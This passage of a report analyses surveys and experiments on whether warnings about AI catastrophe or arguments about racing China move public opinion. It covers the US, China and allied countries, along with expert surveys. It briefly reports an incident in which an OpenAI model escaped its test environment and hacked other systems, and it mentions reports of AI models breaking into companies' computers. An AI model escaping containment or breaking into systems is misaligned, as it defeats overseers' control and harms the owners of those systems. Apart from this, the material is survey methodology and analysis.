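The text on staying ahead of China reported that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI. It quoted a leaked memo in which a National Security Council official compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project. The text on the risks of an arms race warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they couldn't fully understand or control, which could cause accidents such as rapid nuclear escalation. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. The "common humanity"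 text repeated the warning about accidents word for word, but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking's view that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization but could also do good if people managed it properly.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements, shown in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

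The correlation between the two answers was only -0.05, so someone who wanted more military AI was about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation with China. The chapter reports that 29% of those who favored cooperation also favored military investment, which is hard to reconcile with such a weak correlation. If the two answers were nearly unrelated, the share should be about half, so the 29% may be the share of all respondents who agreed with both.

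*Appendix B* of the report gives the answers for each group. The table leaves out people who were neutral or didn't know.

| Text, after the shared introduction | Invest more in military AI: agree, disagree | Cooperate with China: agree, disagree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49%, 14% | 49%, 16% |
| Staying ahead of China | 48%, 17% | 46%, 19% |
| Risks of an arms race | 46%, 20% | 50%, 16% |
| Common humanity | 50%, 13% | 51%, 15% |

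Only the text on the risks of an arms race had a statistically significant effect. The chapter reports that it decreased agreement with military investment by 27%, but in percentage points, agreement fell by only 3, from 49% to 46%. Strong agreement fell by more, from 23% to 18%, and disagreement rose from 14% to 20%.

The 27% is almost certainly a relative fall in the average score. Zhang and Dafoe scored answers from -2 for "strongly disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree". Excluding people who answered "I don't know", the average is 0.62 in the comparison group and 0.43 among those who read about the risks, a fall of 31%. If the people who didn't know are included and given the overall average of 0.55, the two averages become 0.61 and 0.45, a fall of 27%.

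This kind of percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the answers had run from 1 to 5 instead of from -2 to 2, the same change would have been a fall of about 5%. A clearer measure is the lead of support over opposition for military investment, which was 35 points in the comparison group and 26 points among those who read about the risks.

Even this modest effect may be partly due to chance. The researchers tested how three texts affected responses to two statements, which makes six comparisons. If no text had any effect, the chance that at least one comparison would look significant could still be as high as about one in four. The common humanity text contained the same warning about accidents and nuclear escalation, yet support for military investment was no lower among its readers. Perhaps Musk's quotation made the difference, because he blamed the competition itself, while Hawking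 ended his on a hopeful note.

More surprisingly, the text about staying ahead of China did not increase support for military investment. One likely reason is that the comparison group had also just read about an arms race with China. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding to the China race argument, and provides little evidence of how people would respond to hearing it for the first time. Many respondents may also have already known what the memo told them. Elsewhere in the survey, a random half of the sample rated American AI research and the other half rated China's. Of those rating China's, 53% called it above average or the best in the world, compared with 46% of those rating America's.

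The groups, of about 500 people each, were also too small to detect modest effects reliably. If a text had persuaded an extra 5% of a group to agree with a statement, the difference would have been statistically significant only about one time in three. The chapter's conclusion that the messages "do little" is fair, but some may have had slightly larger effects than the results suggest.

### A poll that asked the same question twice

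America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) reports a far larger change. The polling firm McLaughlin & Associates and former House Speaker Newt Gingrich's company, Gingrich360, surveyed 2,000 registered voters online from May 11 to 14, 2024, with a stated margin of error of 2.2 points.

The pollsters first asked whether voters preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that limit its development, and 66% chose limits while 19% chose speed. They then asked whether rapid AI development or a Chinese lead was the greater risk, and 43% said a Chinese lead. They also asked how much voters trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements to limit AI, and 74% said they had no trust. When the pollsters repeated the first question with "Now" added at the start, 50% chose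 limits and 33% chose speed.

Support for limits fell from 66% to 50% and support for speed rose from 19% to 33%, so the lead for limits shrank from 47 points to 17 within a few minutes. "Don't know" rose by 2 points. The project's statement that 14% of Americans changed their opinion in favor of rapid development gives only the net change. More than 14% may have switched to speed while others switched away from it.

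A comparison group would have shown how much of the 30-point change was due to the questions about China. Suppose the pollsters had asked another 2,000 voters the same question twice, with questions about road repairs in between, and the lead for limits had fallen from 47 to 40 points. Repetition would then explain 7 points of the original change and the questions about China the other 23. Without such a group, the effect of repetition could be zero or much more than 7 points. The word "Now" may have increased it, since respondents could take it to mean that the previous questions should have changed their answer.

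Even with a comparison group, the poll couldn't show which question about China mattered. Some voters may have reacted to the possibility of China taking the lead, and others to the possibility of it cheating on an agreement. The pollsters also warned voters about the risks of America slowing down, but not about the risks of speeding up.

The results by generation offer a partial substitute for a comparison group.

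| Group | Limits and speed, first time | Limits and speed, second time | Fall in the lead for limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 66%, 19% | 50%, 33% | 30 points |
| Baby boomers and older | 73%, 14% | 52%, 30% | 37 points |
| Generation X | 65%, 16% | 46%, 36% | 39 points |
| Millennials | 60%, 25% | 50%, 33% | 18 points |
| Generation Z | 55%, 34% | 53%, 35% | 3 points |
| Republicans | 66%, 19% | 50%, 35% | 32 points |
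| Democrats | 64%, 24% | 50%, 36% | 26 points |

The youngest voters hardly changed their answers when asked the same question a second time. They were also the least worried about a Chinese lead. Almost half of Generation Z had at least some trust that the Chinese Communist Party would comply with an agreement, and 30% had none. Among the oldest voters, 89% had none. If repetition alone had caused the shift, young voters should have shifted too, so a good part of the 30-point change was probably about China, although older people may also have been more open to the pollsters' suggestion.

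Republicans and Democrats moved by similar amounts, which supports the idea that fear of China shifts both parties in the same direction. The questions about China also greatly reduced the differences between generations. The oldest voters began much more cautious than the youngest, but afterward limits led by 22 points among the oldest and 18 among the youngest.

The 74% who distrusted China probably include some people with mild doubts. Respondents could choose a great deal of trust, some trust, no trust or "don't know", so someone who trusted China only a little had no obvious answer. Asking about the "Chinese Communist Party" instead of "China" may also have raised the figure.

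Distrust of China didn't necessarily make voters want faster AI development. At least 24% had no trust in Chinese compliance and still preferred limits at the end. At least 10% considered a Chinese lead the greater risk but didn't choose the fastest possible development. In a fairly cautious summary, the sponsor, America's New Majority Project, says that the prospect of a Chinese lead "can soften support for restrictions".

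### Warnings about extinction

The best experiments on extinction messages are newer and much larger. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons, from the online panel Prolific.

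Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a comparison group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

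The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, about 3% of the range, and it wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. Some correction was necessary because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

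Headlines about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points out of five. The best evidence of a reduction comes from the second experiment, where the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, though this narrowly missed significance after correction. The third experiment, which had more participants, showed no such drop, and every group in it rated immediate harms as more likely than extinction.

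That is good evidence that worrying about one danger doesn't make individual readers worry less about others. It is weaker evidence about governments and newspapers, which have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, makes this distinction and notes that the experiments leave open whether extinction warnings affect funding and regulators' attention.

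These effects are changes in what people believe AI could do. A reader who comes to see AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe may not want development to slow down, let alone want China to lead.

Opinions changed more at a Harvard event, though its audience was very unusual. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 people's answers from before and after the event.

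The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, but people chose among seven ranges, so the median moved up by only one range. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority was 93% before anyone had spoken and 96% afterward, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

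People who said they knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This pattern is plausible because newcomers had more to learn. But the organizers asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when a surprising talk may have made some people feel they had known less than they thought.

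The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book about extinction, and about half of the roughly 180 are missing from the comparison. Some may have left early because the talk annoyed them. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk, without a control group. The results show how much an hour of argument can move interested people who already lean the speaker's way, but a typical voter may react quite differently.

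### What makes a warning believable

Message testing from summer 2026 suggests that a catastrophe warning works better when paired with a real incident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI. In the first round, the scripts cited Musk, Altman and Amodei to support the warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

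In the second round, the researchers replaced the three executives with an account of an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. The researchers report a "sizable persuasive effect".

They give no figures, however, and the incident was not the only change. The new script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it called AI "dehumanizing" where the old one had said it made people dumber. The incident could be responsible for the whole improvement, but focus groups can't establish that.

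The warnings also may not have been needed to win support for rules. In the first round, participants supported six policies, including government tests and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Some conservative men raised the China race argument, apparently unprompted, objecting that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. But most of them responded by supporting a binding international agreement rather than rejecting regulation.

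### Hearing both sides

In politics, people seldom hear one argument alone. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tries to imitate a debate in its surveys by giving people a briefing and the strongest arguments on both sides before asking them to decide. Experts from both sides review the material. The program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers a survey of 1,202 adults conducted from July 30 to August 7, 2025.

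The proposal closest to the China race argument was an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control. Opponents argued that if America restrained itself and its allies, enemies that used such weapons could gain an advantage. Between 60% and 64% found each argument against the treaty convincing, and between 74% and 81% found each argument for it convincing. In the end, 74% favored the treaty, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. So for each argument against the treaty, at least 34% of the public found the argument convincing but still favored the treaty.

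People responded similarly to a proposal that AI programs should pass a test before making important decisions, such as those about loans or medical care. The most convincing argument against it was that federal bureaucrats would gain too much power and could build their own biases into the tests. It convinced 69% of respondents, while 60% were convinced that caution would hurt innovation. But 79% favored the tests, so at least 48% found the argument about bureaucrats convincing and favored the tests anyway. The full questions are in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

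A high rating for an argument is therefore poor evidence that it changes anyone's vote. The survey also can't show how far the arguments moved people, because it didn't measure their opinions beforehand or include a group that was given no arguments. The results do suggest that support for AI rules can hold up when people are given a decent case against them. It is less certain that support would hold up against the specific claim that China will take the lead, because the weapons argument mentioned only "enemies", and a treaty would in principle bind other countries too.

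### The two arguments against each other

When Zhang and Dafoe tested a text about racing China and a text about catastrophe on random parts of one sample, the catastrophe text moved opinion further. The catastrophe was a war involving AI, not extinction, but the text included the fear that people would deploy systems they couldn't control. People who read it agreed with cooperation more than with military investment, by 0.18 points on a scale from -2 to 2. Among people who read about staying ahead of China, cooperation trailed by 0.09 points, almost the same gap as in the comparison group.

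Reading about the risks of an arms race didn't make most people see the two policies as alternatives. Among those who did this reading, the correlation between the two answers was -0.12 (*Appendix C*), which is stronger than the -0.06 in the comparison group but still close to zero.

The raw numbers from America's New Majority Project suggest instead that the argument about China is more powerful. The lead for limits fell by 30 points after questions about China, while the lead for military investment was 9 points lower among people who had read about the risks of an arms race. If the questions caused only a third of the 30-point drop, the two arguments were about equally powerful. The generational pattern suggests that the true share was higher, so the argument about a race with China may well have more effect on Americans who haven't been primed with it, at least those over about 40. No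 experiment described here found that a warning about extinction changed policy preferences as much, though none of the large ones reports how such a warning affects support for limits on AI.

It is also unclear how long these changes lasted, because the researchers measured them in the same sitting as the message or at the end of the same evening. Other research on persuasion suggests that they would fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study of conversations with human and AI persuaders, the effects on participants' views shrank substantially within months, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable at follow-up. A voter will probably forget a single paragraph about China read in a survey. Hearing the president repeat the argument every week may have a more lasting effect, but no single survey can reproduce that repetition.

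Much has also changed since 2018, when many respondents had probably never considered either argument. By late September 2026, most Americans had heard that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so another warning might add little. But people giving a new warning could cite reports of AI models breaking into other companies' computers, which is more evidence than Musk and Hawking had.

A new experiment could assign people to read about China, extinction, both or neither, and then ask them all whether America should slow down even if China takes the lead. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between any two groups, it would need about 1,570 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 6,300 in all, and more if the researchers questioned them again a month later.

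## Opinion in China and elsewhere, and support for an agreement with China

A voter who opposes slowing AI down because China would take the lead might support it if China slowed down too. American polls that mention some kind of international agreement mostly find more support for it than for caution that would give China the lead. But the questions differ in so many other ways that nobody can say how much of the extra support comes from China's participation.

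An agreement also requires other countries to be willing to join. Many people in allied countries share Americans' unease about AI but believe China is already ahead. Chinese respondents are far more optimistic about the technology. The few who have answered questions about a pause mostly didn't want one, though their answers need to be interpreted cautiously.

### Who is ahead, according to 15 countries

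Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China, and published the results in June 2026. Dahlkamp (2026), in *People around the world see a winner on AI*, reported that people in 11 countries, including Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, saw China as the leader in AI. Only Americans, Japanese, Indians and Vietnamese put the United States first.

The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a "clear majority" for China in those 11 countries, but that description is wrong for at least four of them. The table uses figures from Takoe Kino's *Китай обходит США в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026), a Russian version of an article in the technology magazine Futurism.

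| Country | United States ahead | China ahead | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| Mexico | 36% | 49% | 15% |
| United Kingdom | 26% | 44% | 30% |
| Canada | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| France | 27% | 40% | 33% |

Public First had asked a similar question with Politico in February, about advanced technology in general. According to a Russian news agency's summary, ПРАЙМ's *Глобальную технологическую гонку выигрывает Китай, показал опрос* (2026), 53% of Britons, 54% of Canadians and 50% of the French chose China, and about 35% in each country chose the United States. China and the United States both scored higher in February than in June. Among people who picked one of the two, China's share was about 60% in all three countries in both months, so the belief looks fairly stable.

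The American result is harder to accept. In the month Public First's poll came out, Pew Research Center found that only 12% of Americans thought their country was more advanced than China, compared with 51% in Public First's poll. Another 18% told Pew that the two countries were equally advanced. Even if all of them had chosen the United States, along with enough unsure respondents to reduce the unsure share to Public First's 25%, Pew's figure would have been only 38%.

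The rest of the gap must come from the wording, the samples or both. People may take "leading" to mean having the biggest companies and the best-known chatbots, and "more advanced" to refer to the technology itself. Either way, it isn't safe to assume that most Americans think they are losing, and arguments based on Pew's 12% are weaker than they seem.

The argument about racing China means something different to Canadians and Britons, because their own countries aren't going to win and many of them think the United States has already lost its lead. The Next Web reported that respondents trusted AI models from their own country most, followed by Japanese models, with American ones just behind. China drew both strong trust and strong distrust. More than three quarters of respondents wanted their data kept in their own country, which suggests that they worry about depending on either the United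 States or China.

### Unease among America's allies

Just over a third of people in Public First's poll listed AI development among their biggest worries for the next five years. Fewer listed geopolitical rivalries, though some people could have chosen AI development because they feared their country was falling behind in it. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that job losses, misuse and losing control of advanced systems were among the most common fears, and that many people described AI "taking control".

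Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, followed by the French, British and Germans. Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians. The share of Americans who told Public First that AI would make society better fell from 40% in 2025 to 31% in 2026, while the share who said it would make society worse rose from 36% to 40%. Among Americans aged 18 to 24, a 4-point lead for "better" became a 13-point lead for "worse" over the same period.

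British views of the pace of AI are very close to American ones. Diffusion's *UK Compass*, published in June 2026, found that 65% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 2% thought it too slow. The American figures in the Los Angeles Times were 64% and 8%. Perhaps fewer Britons say "too slow" because fewer see their country as competing in AI, but a 6-point difference between two pollsters could have other causes. In Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), 66% of Australian women and 59% of Australian men said in January that AI was developing "too fast".

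British enthusiasm for AI has also fallen. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reports that 29% of Britons were excited by products using AI, down 8 points in a year. The average across 32 countries was 51%. The share of Britons who saw more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38%.

As in the American polls, this unease isn't necessarily a fear of extinction. These questions also didn't cover whether Britain or Australia should slow down if China didn't.

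Trust in China as a regulator of AI varies widely between countries. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that across 25 countries, a median of 27% trusted China to regulate AI effectively and 60% did not. A median of 37% trusted the United States to do so, and 53% trusted the European Union.

A year later, China ranked first in Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026), with a median of 43% trusting it to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union. But this survey covered a different set of 12 countries, most of them middle-income, where people tend to like China more. Comparing the two surveys therefore doesn't show whether trust in China rose.

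These answers may have little to do with AI policy, since few respondents have probably studied Chinese AI law. In Peru, 57% of people with a favorable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavorable view. Trusting a government to regulate companies at home is also different from trusting it to keep an agreement with a rival.

### What surveys in China can show

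Chinese opinion of AI is usually described as enthusiastic. *China's Last Bus*, an Asterisk essay on the history behind these attitudes, cites Stanford University figures showing that more than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans.

The most useful evidence on extinction and a slowdown comes from a much narrower group of elite university students. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China. Of these students, 35% favored a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 43% opposed it. In American polls with similar questions a year earlier, 51% to 61% favored a pause.

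17% of the students agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. They also ranked AI last in a list of possible causes of extinction, as Americans had done in 2023. But when they ranked the risks of AI, existential risk received the second-most first-place votes, behind surveillance and loss of privacy. They seem to have considered extinction one of the more serious risks of AI, but an unlikely one.

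Although 80% of the students expected AI to do more good than harm, 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate it. A survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a research organization in Beijing, also found broad support for regulation. About 27% of its Chinese respondents supported pausing work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% or so supported a pause on all large models, but 91% wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance.

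61% of the students disagreed with the statement that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 26% agreed. People tend to agree with statements put to them, which should have lowered the 61%. Some of those who disagreed may have doubted that AI would be developed safely at all, but presumably not many, since 80% expected AI to do more good than harm.

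Fear of the authorities is a more serious problem. The survey was anonymous, but students gave their ID on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payment service, to collect a small fee. Corvino and Li acknowledge that the questions on regulation and cooperation were political and that the answers matched the government's preferences. Cautious students would have overstated their support for both. They might also have understated their support for a pause, because Beijing treats AI as vital to the economy.

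The surveillance result suggests that not all the students were being careful in their answers. China's government runs one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems, and students still named surveillance as the risk that concerned them most. They could, however, have been thinking of surveillance by companies or foreign governments.

Corvino and Li asked their questions directly, but survey researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment. They give half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "China should pause AI development". Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals their own opinion of the sensitive one. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% agree with it.

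Even honest answers may mean something different in China. *China's Last Bus* argues that Chinese enthusiasm for AI often includes a fear of being left behind, which many people learned when state companies laid off tens of millions of workers in the 1990s. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this the "last bus" mentality, the belief that anyone who misses this chance won't get another. According to the essay, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses in 2023. Someone who took one out of fear for her job could truthfully tell a pollster that AI is beneficial.

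Some evidence supports this interpretation, though it is not itself a survey result. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier comparison in which Chinese participants accepted AI more readily than Germans but were not clearly less afraid of it. The paper's own study also found Chinese participants more optimistic, but its sample of 60 Chinese and 52 German volunteers makes this weak evidence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that optimism and nervousness about AI products rose together worldwide.

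Evidence on rivalry with the US is less direct. The *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), from CISS, a research center at Tsinghua University, found that Chinese respondents believed the US was trying to contain China's development but still supported economic cooperation with the US. Both views are close to Beijing's position, so respondents who were wary of speaking freely would have given much the same answers.

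Educated Chinese are probably more hopeful about AI than Americans and less drawn to a pause. The 40-point gap in optimism is too large for caution alone to explain. The exact percentages are much less certain, and a 2024 survey of elite students can't show what China's whole population thought in 2026.

### Fear of AI and support for military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found that people who fear AI are, if anything, more likely to support its use in weapons. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for the study in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Taiwan, the United States, the United Kingdom, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

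Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from satellite image analysis to a defense system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defense system had the least support in every country, but its average rating was below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. Support was generally higher in China and Taiwan, where respondents also distinguished less between lethal and non-lethal uses.

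The researchers then estimated how each attitude was related to support for the six uses combined, holding the other attitudes constant. Belief in AI's benefits was the strongest predictor. People who rated those benefits one point higher on a seven-point scale rated their support for military AI 0.45 points higher on average. For hawkishness, or readiness to use military force, the difference was 0.17 points.

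For belief in AI's risks it was also positive, at 0.10, although the researchers had predicted a negative relationship. Their measure of risk covered job losses, voter manipulation, loss of control over people's lives and existential threats to humanity, so the result isn't about extinction in particular. They suggest that people who consider AI powerful and dangerous may think their army needs it. Or such people may regard AI as important, for good and ill. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

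If the first explanation is right, warnings about extinction might not produce support for restraint. A German who reads that AI could kill everyone might conclude that Germany needs more AI. The relationship is small, though, and two people three points apart in their view of the risks would differ by only about 0.3 points in their support.

Trust in China was not clearly related to support for military AI in any of the nine countries, including the United States and Taiwan. If fear of China were driving support for AI weapons, the people who trusted China least should have been the most supportive. The researchers controlled for hawkishness, which may hide part of this effect, because people may be hawkish partly because of China. People who distrusted Russia were more supportive in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain. Americans and Britons who trusted the United States more were also slightly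 more supportive.

People who believed that common rules and cooperation helped to secure peace were slightly more supportive of military AI, again the reverse of what the researchers had expected. Supporters of an AI treaty can't assume that everyone who likes treaties will want one that limits their own country's army.

### Slowing down alone or together

Suppose 35 voters in 100 would support slowing AI down whatever China did, 25 would support it only if China did the same, 25 would never support it and 15 don't know. A poll about a unilateral slowdown would find 35% in favor, and a poll about a joint slowdown would find 60%. An agreement with China could win over the 25 conditional supporters.

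To count them, a pollster would have to ask randomly chosen groups the same question, changing only China's behavior between groups. None of the American polls in the table did that. The table lists them roughly in order, starting with those in which other countries would also be restrained and ending with the one in which China takes the lead.

| Poll | What people were asked to support | What China or others would do | Result |
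|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, November 2023 | Banning AI in drone warfare | China agrees to the ban | 59% to 20% |
| Program for Public Consultation, 2025 | A treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | Other countries join, but enemies might not | 74% in favor |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Shared international safety standards | China might carry on without restrictions | 55% to 26% |
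| Politico, September 2026 | Pausing AI development | Not mentioned | 48% to 31% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Developing AI responsibly | Countries like China take the lead | 35% to 43% |

The first result comes from Corvino and Li, who cite it for comparison with their students. It is the only one in which China is a party to the agreement, and support was nearly three to one. But a ban on AI in drones would leave both countries free to build the most powerful AI they could, and voters who support that ban might still oppose stopping work on the models themselves.

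The third and fifth rows are easier to compare, since both concern AI in general and in both cases people were told that China may gain. Support was 20 points higher for shared standards than for responsible development with China in the lead. Some of that gap must be due to the milder threat in the question about shared standards, because a country that ignores the rules hasn't necessarily won. Still, an agreement did not put most people off, even when they were told that China might not respect it.

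The most likely conditional supporters are the 13% or more of Americans who backed a pause in Politico's September poll but did not choose responsible development if China would take the lead, though some of them may have been unsure.

Polls on banning superintelligence are similarly unclear about whether the ban would be American or worldwide. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported that 63% of respondents in a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, but they could have been picturing either. An American ban and a worldwide one would have very different consequences if a Chinese company were close behind.

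### Agreements with a government people distrust

Distrust of China is the obvious objection to an agreement. In 2024, 74% of American voters had no trust that the Chinese Communist Party would comply with one. If the same people had also answered the question about drones, at least 33% would have favored an agreement with a government they didn't trust to keep it.

That may be reasonable, because an AI agreement that let inspectors into data centers would rely less on good faith than one that rested on promises. Respondents who were asked about trust weren't told which kind of agreement was meant. Other voters may like the idea of an agreement but would stop supporting it at the first report of Chinese cheating. About half of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents in 2018 favored cooperation even if it meant giving up some American advantages, but respondents weren't asked what should happen if China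 broke its word.

Some Americans would prefer to restrain China without its consent. In 2024, half of the voters surveyed in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* wanted the United States to use its lead to stop every country from building powerful AI. This policy would suit people who want limits but expect China to cheat on an agreement.

A joint pause raises the opposite difficulty, because it would leave both countries roughly where they are. Americans who believe they are ahead could see it as a way to keep their lead, while those who believe China is ahead could see it as giving up the chance to catch up. Chinese people who think the US government wants to contain their country have reason to distrust an American proposal to pause, especially if they believe the United States still has the better models.

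## How experts and policymakers rank the two

Officials will decide whether the United States races China or negotiates with it, and they often ask technical experts for advice. If officials and experts see extinction risk and competition with China differently from the public, policy may not follow the polls.

There is little evidence on how experts and policymakers rank AI extinction risk against competition with China. AI researchers appear less worried than American voters about extinction, and they want AI to develop faster. Surveys of officials mostly cover other subjects, such as regulation or the chance of war. None of the results below comes from asking officials to weigh extinction against a Chinese lead in AI.

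### Machine-learning researchers in 2019

The oldest useful comparison comes from Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences on machine learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Each respondent saw five of 13 issues, chosen at random, and rated how important it was for tech companies and governments to manage each one carefully, from 0 ("not at all important") to 3 ("very important").

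The researchers gave risks from US-China competition an average score of 1.77, the lowest of the 13 issues. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the American public gave a similar item 2.52 in 2018, which is 0.75 points higher. Across the other 12 issues, the public's average was only about 0.1 points higher than the researchers'.

Zhang and colleagues warn that their wording may have lowered the researchers' score. A researcher might think the risks were real but doubt that companies and governments could reduce them by trying to "carefully manage" them.

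The two groups also read different descriptions of the issues, as the questionnaires show.

| Issue | What researchers read | Researchers' score | What the public read | Public's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China competition | A short phrase about reducing its risks | 1.77 | A paragraph on an arms race, with systems that neither country fully controls and a possible nuclear escalation | 2.52 |
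| Critical AI failures | Failures such as a regional power outage lasting days or a trillion-dollar market crash | 2.57 | Failures that could kill 10% or more of humanity | 2.47 |
| Human values | A short phrase about making AI safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values | 2.35 | The same phrase, with an explanation that AI might physically harm people | 2.55 |

Someone who has just read about automated nuclear escalation will probably call it important to prevent. Unlike the researchers, the public also had to estimate how likely each problem was before rating its importance. These differences could explain much of the 0.75 points.

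Nationality explains less of the gap. Only about half of the researchers worked in North America, but even those with first degrees from US universities rated US-China competition 1.90, far below the public's rating. Researchers with first degrees from European universities rated it 1.59, and those with first degrees from Chinese universities rated it 2.26, though only 17 researchers in the Chinese group answered.

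Even a perfect comparison would not have shown who wanted to beat China, because the public's version asked about preventing an arms race from escalating. A high score is therefore closer to caution than to the argument for racing China. Someone who wanted America to build military AI as fast as possible might well have given a low score.

The researchers rated critical failures far above US-China competition, while the public rated the two about equally. But the failures the researchers read about were much less severe than extinction. The public read about a catastrophe that might kill hundreds of millions of people and still rated it lowest of the 13. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people give less importance to dangers they consider unlikely, even if the results would be terrible.

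The groups differ most clearly in whom they trust. On another scale from 0 to 3, measuring trust to shape AI in the public interest, researchers working in the United States gave the American military 0.73 and the public gave it 1.56. Researchers trusted the United Nations more than the public did (1.74 versus 1.06). Researchers with these views would presumably prefer an international agreement to a military race, whatever they think of China.

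### Eighteen scenarios in 2023

A later study, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), used the same wording to ask experts and voters to rate 18 scenarios by how likely they were in the next decade or two and how much they would affect society.

One scenario was an AI arms race that leads to direct military conflict between the United States and China. In another, a country gains an advantage in AI that pushes the world toward authoritarian government. For that scenario, respondents rated the impact of "losing an AI race", which is close to the fear behind the argument for racing China. Three existential scenarios were an AI takeover of the world's governments, the collapse of civilization and human extinction.

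Voters and experts both thought the existential scenarios much less likely than economic or ethical harms, such as job losses or weaker privacy, but much more damaging if they happened. Voters generally gave higher ratings than experts for both likelihood and impact, including for the likelihood of the existential scenarios. The researchers could not tell whether voters were too alarmed or experts too relaxed, and they note that experts may have an incentive to play down risks their own work could create.

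The paper charts each scenario, but its text mostly compares broad classes of risk and does not report whether either group ranked losing the race above or below extinction. The results suggest that people who fear one also tend to fear the other. Voters who thought geopolitical dangers likely also tended to think catastrophes likely, and experts who expected more damage from great power conflict and authoritarianism also expected more from catastrophes. Some of this may only reflect respondents who rated every risk high, but the results give no sign that people who worry about one danger dismiss the other.

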